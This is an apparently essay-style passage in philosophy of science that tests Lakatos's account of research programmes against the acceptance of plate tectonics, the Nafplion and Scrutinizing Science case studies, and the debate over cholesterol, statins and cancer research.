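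Rachel Laudan (1981), in *The Recent Revolution in Geology and Kuhn's Theory of Scientific Change*, asked why geologists accepted continental drift in the 1960s if they had earlier rejected it for lack of a known cause. By 1968 they could say how fast and in what direction each plate moves, but they still didn't know what force moves it. She also thought the usual story understates Wegener's difficulty. He knew of no cause, and any conceivable cause conflicted with the accepted view that the Earth's interior is solid. Yet geologists had already accepted that continents float on what lies beneath them, which conflicted with the same view, because the evidence for it was overwhelming. Laudan concluded that they would have accepted drift without a known cause too if the evidence had been as good, and that they accepted it in the 1960s because its predictions came true.

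Oreskes agrees that the usual story is false, since geologists in the 1920s debated several possible causes. Le Pichon disagrees, calling Wegener's mechanism obviously impossible and saying Jeffreys's simple objection about the strength of the ocean floor was enough to refute it. But Le Pichon and Laudan can both be right. Hess removed the need for continents to push through solid rock, though he did not find the force that moved them. Scientists can accept that something happens without knowing why, and this is much easier if nobody has shown it to be impossible.

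This fits Lakatos well, since he judged progress by novel predictions, not causes. Commentators disagree about Laudan's verdict on Lakatos. According to Caamaño-Alegre, she rejects Lakatos's account because plates and sea-floor spreading were new commitments and no hard core survived them. According to the review of the debate, she recommends the account without its rule about hard cores. She argued that Lakatos cannot explain how a hard core develops, because he assumes that each scientist works inside one programme. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Wilson worked on contraction, expansion and convection at the same time, so he could compare their strengths.

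### Different standards or different starting points?

If all scientists judged theories by the same standards, it would be easy to explain why they agree but hard to explain why they disagree or start new theories. Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method*, suggested that scientists' standards differ and that consensus arrives when a theory meets the strictest of them. Some geologists wanted only a theory that explained many facts, and could join Wegener early. The strictest wanted a confirmed novel prediction and held out until 1966, when the theory met their standard as well as everyone else's.

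This would explain both the long disagreement and its sudden end. It would also let minority views attract enough people to develop them long before they met the majority's standard. But the model works only if a theory that meets the strictest standard also meets all the others, and in 1966 sea-floor spreading did not. Le Pichon had calculated that, if Hess was right, three times as much heat should escape through the floor of the Atlantic as ships had measured, so someone who cared most about heat had no reason to be satisfied by the magnetic stripes.

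Kaiser (1993), in *Philosophers Adrift?*, thought that the episode does not fit the Laudans' model and weakens it. In his view, scientists with the same standards can disagree because they interpret observations using different theories, and because specialists in one field have trouble following results from another. They come to agree when the measurements become precise enough that these differences stop mattering.

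The dispute about heat supports Kaiser. A year after Le Pichon, McKenzie made the same calculation, but he assumed that the rock below was at 550 °C instead of the usual 1,500 °C. The predicted heat is proportional to the temperature, so the prediction fell to about a third and matched the measurements. Le Pichon explains that McKenzie was already convinced of Hess's theory and preferred to adjust a number. Both men wanted the theory to match the measurements. They differed in how confident they were of the theory beforehand, and their standards may have been the same. In fact 1,500 °C was much nearer the truth. Both had overlooked the seawater that circulates through cracks in the rock and carries off much of the heat, which the instruments did not record. Geophysicists found this out only after 1969, when McKenzie's conclusion had already won. His adjustment protected a true claim, even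 though it was the kind of repair that Lakatos called ad hoc.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, argues that evidence alone cannot close a controversy, and that fixism and mobilism had coexisted for centuries as rival styles of thought, each with its own evidence and interpretations. This may help explain why the argument lasted so long, but it does much less to explain why it ended within a year of the Eltanin 19 profile, or why a committed opponent like Le Pichon changed his mind when he saw it. Some opponents never did. Shortly before he died in 1974, Maurice Ewing, Lamont's director, whose ships had collected much of the decisive evidence, told Le Pichon that he hoped each returning ship would bring data refuting plate tectonics.

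### Why did the expanding Earth lose?

Another minority view could also claim the magnetic stripes as evidence. In the 1950s the Tasmanian geologist S. Warren Carey argued that the Earth has grown rapidly, and that the oceans opened as its surface stretched. Bruce Heezen, who had helped discover the rift valley while working at Lamont, adopted the idea. After he presented it at Princeton in 1957, Hess told him that he had shaken the foundations of geology. Hess later proposed that the sea floor opens at the rifts, as Heezen thought, but that old floor sinks at the trenches, so the Earth could stay the same size.

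The expanding Earth also implied symmetrical stripes, because new floor would form at the ridges and move away on both sides. If Eltanin 19 counted against fixism, it did so equally for Hess and for Heezen. Astronomers had been in the same position when they had to choose between Copernicus and Tycho. The rest of the evidence in the spring of 1966 did not clearly favour Hess either:

| Evidence in spring 1966 | Hess's spreading sea floor | Expanding Earth | Ewing's fixed continents |
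|---|---|---|---|
| Little sediment on the ocean floor | explained | explained | unexplained |
| Symmetrical stripes | predicted | follows from the theory | unexplained |
| Heat measured at the ridges | too low by a factor of three | also too low | fits |
| Flat mud in the trenches | conflicts | no conflict | no conflict |
| Constant size of the Earth | consistent | conflicts | consistent |

Ewing's version fitted the heat measurements because he supposed that currents rise deep below the ridges without reaching the surface. An expansionist could even have pointed to the trenches as evidence, since the only visible faults there came from stretching.

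The problem in the last row was the serious one. According to Le Pichon, the theory required the Earth's radius to grow by 75% in a hundred million years, which Ewing thought physically absurd. If the Earth's mass had stayed the same, its average density before the expansion would have been 1.75³, or 5.4, times as great, which is about 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Gold's density is 19. If the Earth's density had stayed the same instead, more than four-fifths of its present mass would have had to be added during the expansion. Geologists had tolerated conflicts with physics in isostasy and drift, but this one was much worse.

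The historian Homer LeGrand thinks the two theories were nearly equal in what they could explain. He attributes the outcome mainly to social factors, since the expansionists were few, had little authority, and did little work in the years that mattered. The philosopher Miriam Solomon agrees that bias helped to eliminate them, but thinks this was useful because geologists who weighed everything impartially would have taken much longer to agree. Both accounts may explain why so few geologists considered expansion in 1966, but they leave out the evidence that followed. By 1967 Jack Oliver and Bryan Isacks, at Lamont, had evidence from earthquakes that the ocean floor descends into the Earth at the trenches. The following year Le Pichon used the spreading rates at the ridges to calculate how fast plates should converge at the trenches, and the results agreed well with where earthquakes occur.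 This evidence showed that the ocean floor sinks, which an expanding Earth does not require.

In the summer of 1966, Lakatos's test would have given a geologist reason to abandon fixism but no reason to prefer either of its two rivals, Hess's programme and the expanding Earth. Within about two years it would have favoured Hess's programme, which had made another successful prediction while expansion had not. Direct measurement took longer. If the Earth's radius had grown by 75% in a hundred million years, it would have increased by about 2.7 centimetres a year on average. In the 1980s satellites became precise enough to measure the movement of the plates, which matched the theory, and they have detected no such growth.

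## Can case histories test the account?

Philosophers chose to study Copernican astronomy and continental drift partly because both ended in a revolution, so these cases can't show how often a progressing minority programme succeeds. It is also unclear whether history can test an account like Lakatos's at all, since it covers how scientists ought to judge theories as well as how they do. Lakatos thought history could, and in 1971 he proposed a test.

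### Lakatos's own test

A rational reconstruction tells the history of science as a series of reasonable responses to problems, judged by a stated theory of rationality. Lakatos called the part of a scientific change that the theory can explain as reasonable its internal history, and left the rest, its external history, to psychologists and sociologists. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, he pointed out that the line between the two falls in a different place under each theory of rationality.

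Lakatos proposed that we prefer whichever theory of rationality has more of the best science count as rational. For example, some astronomers kept Newton's theory even though it didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. They were dogmatic by Popper's rule, so a historian has to look for a psychological or social explanation, whereas they were reasonable by Lakatos's standard and no such explanation is necessary.

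Lakatos applied the same reasoning to two older theories. Inductivists, who think scientists accept only what the facts prove, can explain how Kepler got his ellipses from Tycho's observations, but not why scientists collect some facts and ignore others. Conventionalists think scientists choose the simplest way of organising the facts. They can't explain why anyone backs a system before its merits are clear, which is what the first supporters of a minority view have to do.

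Lakatos first considered a stricter test, which would reject any theory of rationality that contradicts leading scientists' own judgements about particular cases. He dropped it partly because his own theory would fail it. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, finds this almost hilarious, but thinks the comparative test is sensible. It does not require a theory to show that every episode was rational, and Lakatos denied that any theory could.

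The comparative test rewards leniency. A theory that called everything scientists do rational would leave nothing to external history and get a perfect score, but it would also approve of the Soviet biologists who gave up Mendelian genetics. So someone has to decide which episodes a good theory should not count as rational. Lakatos usually deferred to scientists but let philosophers overrule them when a school turns into pseudoscience. As Schindler notes, Lakatos did not say when philosophers should step in.

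The result also depends on which problem a historian thinks the scientist was trying to solve. Descartes held that a fluid full of whirlpools carries the planets round the sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges this a fairly rational way to explain the planets' motions, and a much more rational one if Descartes also had to avoid contradicting the Church. He defined motion as relative to the adjoining matter, so the Earth could circle the sun without "moving". A historian can treat the Church's teaching as outside interference or as part of Descartes's problem.

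### History in the footnotes

Lakatos suggested that a historian could tell the internal history in the main text and "indicate in the footnotes how actual history 'misbehaved'". He reasoned that nobody can record everything, so historians always rely on some idea of what good science is when they choose their facts. He thought they should state that idea openly and show where the facts depart from it.

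Lakatos went further and wrote that internal history may sometimes be a "radically improved version" of the facts. For example, he included electron spin in Bohr's programme because it fitted the plan, although Bohr had not thought of spin when he published his model of the atom in 1913 and physicists did not propose it until 1925. The physicist and historian Gerald Holton called this an "ahistorical parody that makes one's hair stand on end". Kuhn said that what Lakatos took for history was "not history at all but philosophy fabricating examples".

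Lakatos later called the remark about footnotes an "unsuccessful joke" and said he had never written history that way. But he did at least once, in his story of Prout and chlorine. Schindler considers the distortions about Prout and Bohr minor. That seems right about Bohr, since a programme named after him can include other people's ideas. The distortion about Prout matters more, because Lakatos wanted an example of a scientist who keeps a theory he knows to be in trouble. The real Prout was not one, but Lakatos could have used Marignac instead.

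### Is the test circular?

If a philosopher uses Lakatos's theory to decide which facts belong to the internal history of a revolution, and then cites that history as evidence for the theory, he would have found support whatever had happened. Using a history written to fit Popper's theory doesn't solve the problem, because it would favour Popper in the same way. In a 1980 review, Kuhn denied that there are neutral facts to appeal to, since "history is interpretative throughout". He did grant that better histories often give a central role to more of the evidence.

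The danger is real, but historians can establish many facts without a theory of rationality. When Lakatos and Zahar denied that Copernicus's tables were much more accurate than Ptolemy's, they cited the historian Owen Gingerich, who was not trying to defend research programmes. Brush's survey of what physicists wrote about starlight and Mercury counted against Lakatos's first definition of novelty. Schindler gives another example. The philosopher Stathis Psillos argued that supporters of the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid, made their successful predictions without relying on the fluid being real. Further historical work showed that he was wrong, and philosophers now widely accept this.

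Thodoris Dimitrakos, a philosopher of science, considers circularity the real problem with Lakatos's account and sets aside some of the other complaints as uncharitable. As Frigg and colleagues summarise his chapter in their 2025 volume, he proposes three changes:

1. Separate rational reconstruction, a philosopher's tool for evaluating theories of rationality, from normative explanation, which belongs to the writing of history.
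2. Give up Popper's idea that theories and arguments exist in a world of their own, apart from physical things and people's minds. Dimitrakos instead places Lakatos within liberal naturalism, roughly the view that reasons and norms are part of the natural world even though the natural sciences do not describe them.
3. Evaluate a theory of rationality from within, instead of using history to choose between it and its rivals.

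A historian gives a normative explanation, for example, if she says that Le Pichon changed his mind because the Eltanin profile was good evidence against his thesis. She has to show that he saw the profile and judged it to be good evidence against his thesis, so she can't replace him with an improved version of him. The first change therefore rules out inventions like the one about Prout. The drawback of the third change is that Lakatos's followers could no longer use history to show that Popper's or Kuhn's account is worse than theirs, which was the purpose of the 1971 test. They could use it only to find faults in their own account.

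### Lakatos and Kuhn on the same test

Schindler compares Lakatos and Kuhn by Lakatos's own test and finds no difference. Both can explain why it is reasonable for scientists to keep refuted theories. Kuhn gave two reasons: scientists would get little done if they stopped for every anomaly, and every theory conflicts with some data, so rejecting all refuted theories would leave them with none. Lakatos accepted the second reason. He discussed Kuhn's thesis that theories are "born refuted" in an unpublished 1967 draft, which Schindler takes as evidence that Lakatos got the idea from Kuhn. Kuhn complained that Lakatos could not see that his hard core, protective belt and degenerating phase corresponded to Kuhn's paradigm, normal science and crisis.

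Lakatos accused Kuhn of offering no rational rules for changing theories. Yet Lakatos himself thought scientists may stay with a degenerating programme if they do not deceive themselves about the risk, which gives them no rule for when to leave. Schindler finds no historical fact that Lakatos can explain as rational and Kuhn can't.

Dimitrakos (2024), in *Kuhn's Philosophy of History of Science and the Defense of Scientific Rationality*, argues that Kuhn can't defend the rationality of science because he can't distinguish being justified from being taken to be justified. Dimitrakos traces this to Kuhn's combination of naturalism, dependence on historical context and radical refusal to judge the past from the present. Without the distinction, a consensus would be justified simply because specialists thought it was. Kuhn could point to his condemnation of the Soviet campaign against genetics,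 but that shows only that a group can break its own standards, not that those standards are good.

Kuhn also held that science as a whole is our best example of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, he said he held this as a matter of principle rather than fact. If so, no historical case could count against this claim.

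### The Nafplion studies

Lakatos died in February 1974. That September his students and colleagues met at Nafplion in Greece to discuss case studies written with his account in mind. They published the studies in 1976 in two volumes, one on the physical sciences and one on economics.

In "Why did oxygen supplant phlogiston?", Alan Musgrave argued that the oxygen programme kept making new predictions between 1770 and 1785, some of which experiments confirmed, while the rival theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston no longer progressed. John Worrall argued that physicists passed over Thomas Young's wave theory of light because it had not yet done better than the particle theory, rather than out of reverence for Newton. Peter Clark defended the physicists who turned away from atoms in the late nineteenth century, arguing that the kinetic theory was then degenerating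 and thermodynamics was not. Each study used Lakatos's account to argue that a choice historians had blamed on prejudice or philosophical fashion was reasonable.

Elie Zahar's study of why Einstein's programme replaced Lorentz's is more awkward for Lakatos's account. He concluded that Lorentz's programme was still progressing in 1905, and that Einstein's overtook it in confirmed predictions only when it explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Many leading physicists had accepted special relativity by then. Zahar could say that Einstein had the better heuristic from the start, but a heuristic is much harder to check than a prediction.

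Oxygen, waves, atoms and relativity all won in the end. Even the studies of rejected theories were about theories that later came back, and their authors knew it. This is a serious bias. Suppose that ten minority programmes in some science became the consensus, and that nine of them had made novel predictions that came true. Suppose also that ninety others failed. How impressive the nine are depends on the failures:

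| Failed programmes with confirmed novel predictions | All programmes with such predictions | Share of these that won |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 90 | 12 | 75% |
| 45 of 90 | 54 | 17% |

A philosopher who studies only the winners will find nine out of ten in both cases.

Some losing programmes made such predictions. Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston, came to believe that hydrogen was phlogiston. He predicted that heating what we now call a metal oxide in hydrogen would give back the metal, and it did. The expanding Earth hypothesis also implied the symmetrical stripes on the sea floor.

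A fair sample would cover every rival programme that scientists proposed in a field during some period, including those that failed. Researchers would judge each programme's predictions from documents of the time, ideally without knowing the outcome. They would also need fields in which the consensus held for decades, to see whether it held because the dominant programme was progressing, because no rival appeared, or for some other reason. Such a sample would be hard to assemble because failed programmes tend to leave fewer records and fewer historians study them.

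### Testing the claims one by one

Larry Laudan, Rachel Laudan and Arthur Donovan led the one large attempt to test such theories systematically. They complained that philosophers had used history to illustrate their views without really testing them. *Scientific Change* (1986), by Larry Laudan and seven colleagues, lists the claims of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend, Laudan and several others under 39 headings, with page references. To make the claims comparable, they rewrote them in neutral language, so that paradigms, research programmes and research traditions all became "guiding assumptions".

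Some of the claims contradict one another. Kuhn held that competition between sets of guiding assumptions is the exception, while Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan held that it is the rule. The claims that matter most for Lakatos are these:

- Scientists judge guiding assumptions largely by their success at making novel predictions (Lakatos).
- They ignore empirical difficulties as long as the assumptions continue to anticipate novel phenomena (Lakatos).
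- They never reject a set of guiding assumptions unless they have an alternative (Kuhn, Lakatos, Laudan and Feyerabend).

*Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan, 1988) then presented sixteen case studies, in which historians and philosophers each checked a few of the claims against one episode, ranging from Galileo's Copernicanism to plate tectonics. Unlike the Nafplion studies, these included some clear failures, such as Descartes's whirlpools and polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities.

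The claim that large-scale guiding assumptions exist and matter in the physical sciences held up. The editors concluded that there was no foundation for the claims that novel predictions are especially important and that anomalies are insignificant. Their conclusion about novel predictions counts against Lakatos and agrees with what Brush found about physicists after 1919.

The conclusion about anomalies is less damaging to Lakatos's account. It counts against his picture of scientists who put anomalies aside and follow the positive heuristic, but not against his claim that they keep a refuted theory until they have a better one. Scientists can keep a refuted theory without ignoring what refutes it, as astronomers did when they kept Newton's theory and searched for Vulcan for decades.

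Henry Frankel's chapter on continental drift, *Plate Tectonics and Inter-Theory Relations*, suggests that solving a problem rival theories can't solve helps to win over opponents and the undecided. A theory's own supporters are convinced partly by its solving problems that earlier versions of it couldn't. A minority that wants to become the consensus therefore needs to solve problems its rivals can't.

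### Criticisms of the project

The *Scrutinizing Science* project treated Lakatos's account of how scientists should judge a programme as a claim about how they do. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, notes that the editors knew they were removing the theories' normative tone. The philosopher Thomas Nickles objected that they had also ignored what the theories were for and how widely they were meant to apply. A defender of Lakatos could say that novel predictions ought to count even if scientists neglect them. But this defence can't be used for too many cases, because Lakatos's own test requires the best science to come out rational.

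The rewriting also introduced errors. The list credits Lakatos both with the claim that a new set of guiding assumptions "seldom" accommodates all its predecessor's confirmed predictions and with the claim that it "always" does. The second is his, as his first condition for progress shows. The finding on novel predictions depends on which definition of novelty a historian uses, as the dispute over Mercury's orbit shows.

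James Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, liked the idea of testing accounts like Lakatos's against history but doubted that it made sense to check a huge number of separate claims taken from a few philosophers. Duhem's problem applies here too, because if one claim fails, it isn't clear whether Lakatos's whole account is wrong or only an assumption that he could replace.

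Nickles also thought that useful scientific methods nearly always depend on the context and content of the research, so there may be few general patterns to find. The editors reasonably replied that we could only know this after a sustained search. But Perry points out that they took their cases only from the physical sciences and gave each case to a single author, so nobody could see whether two people would judge the same episode the same way. Larry Laudan, one of the editors, was also one of the theorists whose claims they were testing.

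Frankel's two studies of continental drift show how much a verdict can depend on the method used to reach it. In his 1979 study, which followed the magnetic stripes, novel success looked decisive, but it looked rare when he counted solved problems for the project. Both findings can be true, because a count gives the stripes no more weight than any other solved problem.

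## Why can a consensus survive after its programme has stopped progressing?

If Lakatos is right, a programme that degenerates for decades should lose its place. In *Cholesterol and cardio-vascular disease* (2025), a chapter of the centenary volume, John Worrall argues that the programmes defending two important medical theories have consistently degenerated, although doctors still use those theories to advise and treat millions of people. In physics and chemistry, he says, scientists have invariably rejected theories whose programmes degenerated.

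Frigg and colleagues report that the consensus on the first theory lasted many years after degeneration set in and is now showing signs of breaking up, while nearly everyone in medicine still accepts the second. This fits the two main claims about cholesterol and heart disease:

1. Eating a lot of saturated fat, which is found mainly in meat and dairy products, raises the cholesterol in the blood and so causes heart disease. This is the diet-heart hypothesis.
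2. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the particles that carry most of that cholesterol, damages the arteries, so lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. This is the lipid hypothesis.

The second claim could be true even if the first is false or exaggerated. Doctors rely on the second claim when they prescribe statins, which lower LDL. More than 200 million people take statins, according to *Statins, Strokes and Me* (Worrall, 2021).

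### Fat in the diet

The American physiologist Ancel Keys began investigating the link between cholesterol and heart disease in the 1940s (*Ancel Keys and the lipid hypothesis*). Researchers have since amended the diet-heart hypothesis several times. According to *Dietary fat and cardiometabolic health*, they first blamed all fat, then advised people to replace saturated fats with polyunsaturated ones. They also began measuring LDL, high-density lipoprotein (HDL) and other blood fats separately instead of relying on total cholesterol.

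The change from all fat to saturated fat led to new predictions. From feeding experiments, Keys and his colleagues estimated that blood cholesterol, in milligrams per decilitre, changes by about

1.35 × (2S − P),

where S and P are the changes in the percentage of calories that come from saturated and polyunsaturated fat. If someone replaces a tenth of all calories in this way, S is −10 and P is +10, so cholesterol should fall by about 40. Later experiments broadly agreed.

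The evidence that such diets prevent disease is much weaker. In the Minnesota Coronary Experiment of 1968–73, researchers replaced saturated fat with corn oil for thousands of patients in mental hospitals and a nursing home. The patients' cholesterol fell by about 14%, but no fewer of them died. Most patients stayed on the diet for less than a year, so the trial was a weaker test than its size suggests. The researchers did not publish the main results until 1989. A Cochrane review in 2020 pooled the longer trials and found that cutting saturated fat reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 17%, but had little or no effect on deaths.

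The defenders of the diet advice have a reasonable explanation for the weak results. MJA InSight+ (2015) points out that a blood test can show whether someone has taken a drug but usually can't show whether they have followed a diet, and that anyone who gives up one food has to eat another. A trial of less saturated fat is therefore also a trial of whatever replaces it. This is Duhem's problem again, and defenders can use it to excuse any disappointing trial. According to the health writer Rod Tucker, the American Heart Association concluded in 2017 that replacing saturated with unsaturated fat lowers the risk of cardiovascular disease. That is a narrower claim than the advice to avoid fat, and the evidence for it is modest. Worrall's verdict looks most plausible here, though "slow and uncertain progress" may be fairer than "degeneration".

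### Is the lipid hypothesis degenerating?

Sloop applied Lakatos's term to cholesterol before Worrall did. In *A critical analysis of the role of cholesterol in atherogenesis* (1999), he called the theory that high blood cholesterol speeds up disease of the arteries "degenerative science". A later paper, *Flawed Reasoning Allows the Persistence of Mainstream Atherothrombosis Theory*, lists changes to the theory that it regards as ad hoc. For example, immune cells in the artery wall fill with cholesterol, but researchers found that the cells stop taking up ordinary LDL before this happens, so they proposed that LDL must first undergo a chemical change, such as oxidation.

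The idea that oxidation does the damage was not ad hoc in Lakatos's sense, because it had further consequences that others could test. One was that antioxidants might prevent the damage. But in a trial of more than 9,500 people, published in 2000, the antioxidant vitamin E made no difference to heart disease. The paper's other main example is HDL, which researchers thought protected people by carrying cholesterol away from the arteries. Drugs that raised HDL failed to prevent heart attacks, and some researchers then suggested that the extra HDL was "dysfunctional". This part of the programme did degenerate, and most cardiologists have stopped trying to prevent disease by raising HDL.

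The claim about LDL has done much better. Before 1994, trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments had reduced heart attacks without clearly reducing deaths, and some doctors suspected that the treatments caused deaths from other diseases. The 4S trial tested this with 4,444 Scandinavian heart patients. Over about five years, 11.5% of patients on a placebo died, compared with 8.2% of those on a statin.

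Works in Progress' *Should everyone be taking statins?* cites a 2010 analysis that pooled 26 trials with 170,000 participants. For each drop of one millimole per litre in LDL, major vascular events (mainly heart attacks, strokes and operations to open arteries) fell by about 22% and deaths by about 10%.

Statins also reduce inflammation, so these trials alone can't show that the benefit comes from lowering LDL. Genetic studies provide a separate test. In 2003, French researchers traced very high cholesterol in some families to a gene called PCSK9. If LDL causes heart disease, people with a weakened version of the gene should have less of both. In a study published in 2006, white Americans with one such version had 15% less LDL and, over 15 years, 47% less coronary disease. People inherit versions of a gene by chance, so carriers and non-carriers should have similar diets and habits, like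 the two groups in a randomised trial.

Drug companies then developed drugs that block the PCSK9 protein. The table compares these and other treatments that lower LDL:

| Treatment | LDL compared with the control group | Major vascular events | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins, 26 pooled trials | for each 1 mmol/l lower | 22% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Ezetimibe, added to a statin | about 23% lower | 32.7% of patients instead of 34.7% | no fewer |
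| Evolocumab, which blocks PCSK9 | 59% lower | 9.8% of patients instead of 11.3% | no fewer |
| Torcetrapib, which also raises HDL | 25% lower | 25% more | 58% more |
| Evacetrapib, which also raises HDL | over 30% lower | no fewer | no clear difference |

The last two rows are anomalies for the lipid hypothesis. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, which may explain the harm, but evacetrapib hardly raised it. Researchers answered that the number of LDL particles matters more than the cholesterol in them, and evacetrapib had reduced the number of particles much less than the cholesterol. They could test this answer with other evidence. In 2017, a genetic study found that risk followed the number of particles, and a longer trial of a similar drug, anacetrapib, found a small benefit, about as large as they expected.

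By Lakatos's conditions, the programme has been progressive on LDL, because its supporters predicted new facts about a gene and about drugs that work in different ways, and several of these predictions came true. Ohukainen (2013), in *If the wheel ain’t broke, don’t reinvent it*, also judged that the evidence strongly supports a causal role for abnormal blood fats.

According to Medical Brief, sceptics also object that drug companies produced the trial data and that the raw data are not public. This complaint is fair for the trials but does not apply to the genetic studies.

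### Where Worrall still has a point

In his 2021 article, written after he had a stroke, Worrall mainly attacked how researchers report the benefits of statins. Suppose that 30 people in a million would have a stroke or heart attack in the next five years, and that treating all of them would reduce this to 10. The relative reduction is 67%, but the absolute reduction is 20 in a million, so doctors would have to treat 50,000 people to prevent one stroke or heart attack. He notes that treatment in the 4S trial reduced coronary deaths by 41% in relative terms but by only 3.5 percentage points.

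He is right that patients need the absolute figure, but a small absolute benefit doesn't count against LDL causing the disease. In his imaginary example, LDL could be the cause of all 20 events that the drug prevents. He also wrote that the absolute reduction in deaths from all causes in 4S was "a lot lower still", but it was nearly the same, at 3.3 points. His case is stronger for older people. For PROSPER, a trial of people aged 70 to 82, he puts the reduction in all deaths at 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of that size.

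Worrall also objects to composite outcomes, which count deaths together with less serious events. In the evolocumab trial, the benefit came entirely from fewer non-fatal events and operations, so the trial confirmed a prediction of the lipid hypothesis without showing that the drug lengthens lives. He objects as well to trials that measure only cholesterol, because researchers who run them take the lipid hypothesis for granted and so can't be testing it.

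The evidence on statins' side effects is mixed. Worrall points out that many trials exclude people who react badly during a run-in period. Trials also failed to identify the danger of cerivastatin, a statin that its maker withdrew in 2001 after many deaths from muscle breakdown. Worrall gives some weight to patients' reports that their symptoms went away when they stopped taking statins. A small 2020 trial tested such reports in sixty people who had given up statins because of side effects. They took a statin, a placebo or nothing in different months. Their average symptom score was 8.0 with no tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. So most of these symptoms came from taking a tablet, whatever was in it, though a one-year trial can't rule out rarer or slower harms.

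Worrall concluded in 2021 that medicine is wrong to treat taking a statin as the only rational decision for someone like him. He could be right even if the lipid hypothesis is true, because the decision also depends on how people weigh a small benefit against possible harms. Lakatos's term "degenerating" does not apply to a disagreement about how to weigh them.

### What kept the consensus in place?

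If Worrall's 2025 verdict is right, doctors' acceptance did not match the evidence, and we need another explanation for why they did not change their minds. His earlier article suggests one. Hospital staff told him that statins had been "scientifically proved" to work, and he traced this to the guidelines, which give relative figures for benefits but absolute figures for harms. Few doctors have time to weigh the trials themselves, so a consensus of hundreds of thousands of doctors may depend on the judgement of the far fewer who write guidelines.

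Money and reputation may have mattered too. Drug companies pay for many of the trials. According to Medical Brief, the Australian broadcaster ABC withdrew television programmes by the journalist Maryanne Demasi that questioned statins, because of concerns about impartiality. In *Why won't the lipid hypothesis die?*, Demasi complains that guidelines have grown more aggressive as contrary evidence has accumulated. Proto (2021) reports an attack on the other side, in which the website Natural News published a doctored photograph of the cardiologist Steven Nissen, a well-known advocate of statins, in a tinfoil dunce cap.

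But these influences would exist whether or not the consensus was correct. To show that they kept it alive, a historian would need evidence that doctors would otherwise have abandoned it. Neighbouring claims suggest the opposite, since neither money nor official guidelines protected them indefinitely. Pfizer spent about $800 million on torcetrapib and gave it up in 2006, as soon as the trial showed that it was killing people. In 2015 the US dietary guidelines dropped their long-standing limit on cholesterol in food. The diet-heart hypothesis is a better candidate for a consensus kept alive by these influences, since governments recommended eating less saturated fat before any randomised trial had tested their recommendations, and withdrawing the advice would have been embarrassing.

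The lipid programme bears on Lakatos's distinction between internal and external history. A historian who thinks the programme progressed can cite the trials to explain why doctors accepted it. One who thinks it degenerated has to cite guidelines, funding and habit instead. Worrall re-examines the distinction for this reason. On his reading, external history covers decades of ordinary practice across a whole profession, without anything like the persecution that ended Mendelian genetics in the Soviet Union. External history would then be the main part of the story, and Lakatos's account would explain only what ought to have happened.

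Lakatos's account may not require doctors to reject a degenerating theory, though, since it is not clear that they have a better one. Ohukainen was replying to a proposed rival, the "mevalonate hypothesis", which he considered unnecessary and critically flawed. Inflammation is a more serious candidate. *Cholesterol versus Inflammation as Cause of Chronic Diseases* (Panchal and Brown, 2019) discusses a proposal to control inflammation through diet and exercise, which its proponents present as contrary to the lipid hypothesis. In 2017 a trial with about 10,000 heart patients found that an anti-inflammatory drug reduced the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by about 15% without lowering LDL. This did not count against the lipid hypothesis, because inflammation and LDL can both contribute to the disease. Even without a rival theory, however, doctors can stop using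 a drug if a trial finds that it does no better than a placebo.

If the mainstream is right about LDL, the case shows how easily an outsider can misuse the word "degenerating". Any programme that lasts seventy years will have many repairs, and critics can list them without asking what each one predicted. They can also treat a weak claim about diet, a failed one about HDL and a strong one about LDL as a single programme, and judge the strong claim by the other two. Timing also matters, since Sloop gave his verdict in 1999, four years before anyone linked PCSK9 to cholesterol. *Fossils with Feathers and Philosophy of Science*, on a dispute about the origin of birds, notes that degeneration can take a long time to recognise.

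### Trade-offs in cancer research

The philosopher Anya Plutynski doubts that a scale from progress to degeneration suits medical research. In her chapter of the centenary volume, as Frigg and colleagues summarise it, she notes that Lakatos and his followers took nearly all their examples from physics, and occasionally chemistry. She concludes that to understand cancer research we may have to replace his idea of progress with one that recognises trade-offs between scientists' goals.

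Cancer has many causes, which act over different times and at different scales. According to the abstract of a talk in Washington University in St. Louis' *Moral Psychology Lab Meeting*, researchers therefore build models that deliberately focus on one time scale, causal pathway or aspect of the disease. Some researchers treat cancer mainly as a build-up of mutations in cells, while others study how tissue becomes disorganised. Each group's models may leave out much of what the other's describe. Each group can make progress on its own questions without overtaking the other.

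Cancer screening involves another kind of trade-off. In the 3:16 AM interview *Philosophical explanations of cancer biology science and biodiversity*, Plutynski says that routine mammograms from age 40 are likely to produce many false positives and lead doctors to treat some cancers that did not need treatment. Even with better predictions of how many cancers screening finds and how many women it harms, people could still disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

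Lakatos could answer that each group of cancer researchers still makes predictions that succeed or fail, so we can judge each programme by its own record. That seems right, and drug trials test claims about LDL in this way. But he expected programmes to conflict and one to win, and Plutynski's examples suggest this need not happen. Specialists in such a field may agree on many facts and treatments while several programmes continue side by side, and a minority programme can become a respected part of the field without replacing the majority's.

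## How much do age, status and communication decide which view wins?

Lakatos did not say how much external causes such as funding and habit might contribute to a scientific change. Researchers have since tried to measure the effects of scientists' age and status, and to simulate what happens when results spread quickly or slowly among colleagues.

### Do opponents have to die?

Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up used to it. He drew this lesson from a dispute in the 1890s about the laws of heat, in which he could not get a hearing against Wilhelm Ostwald and other famous men. Yet Ostwald later changed his mind and accepted that atoms exist.

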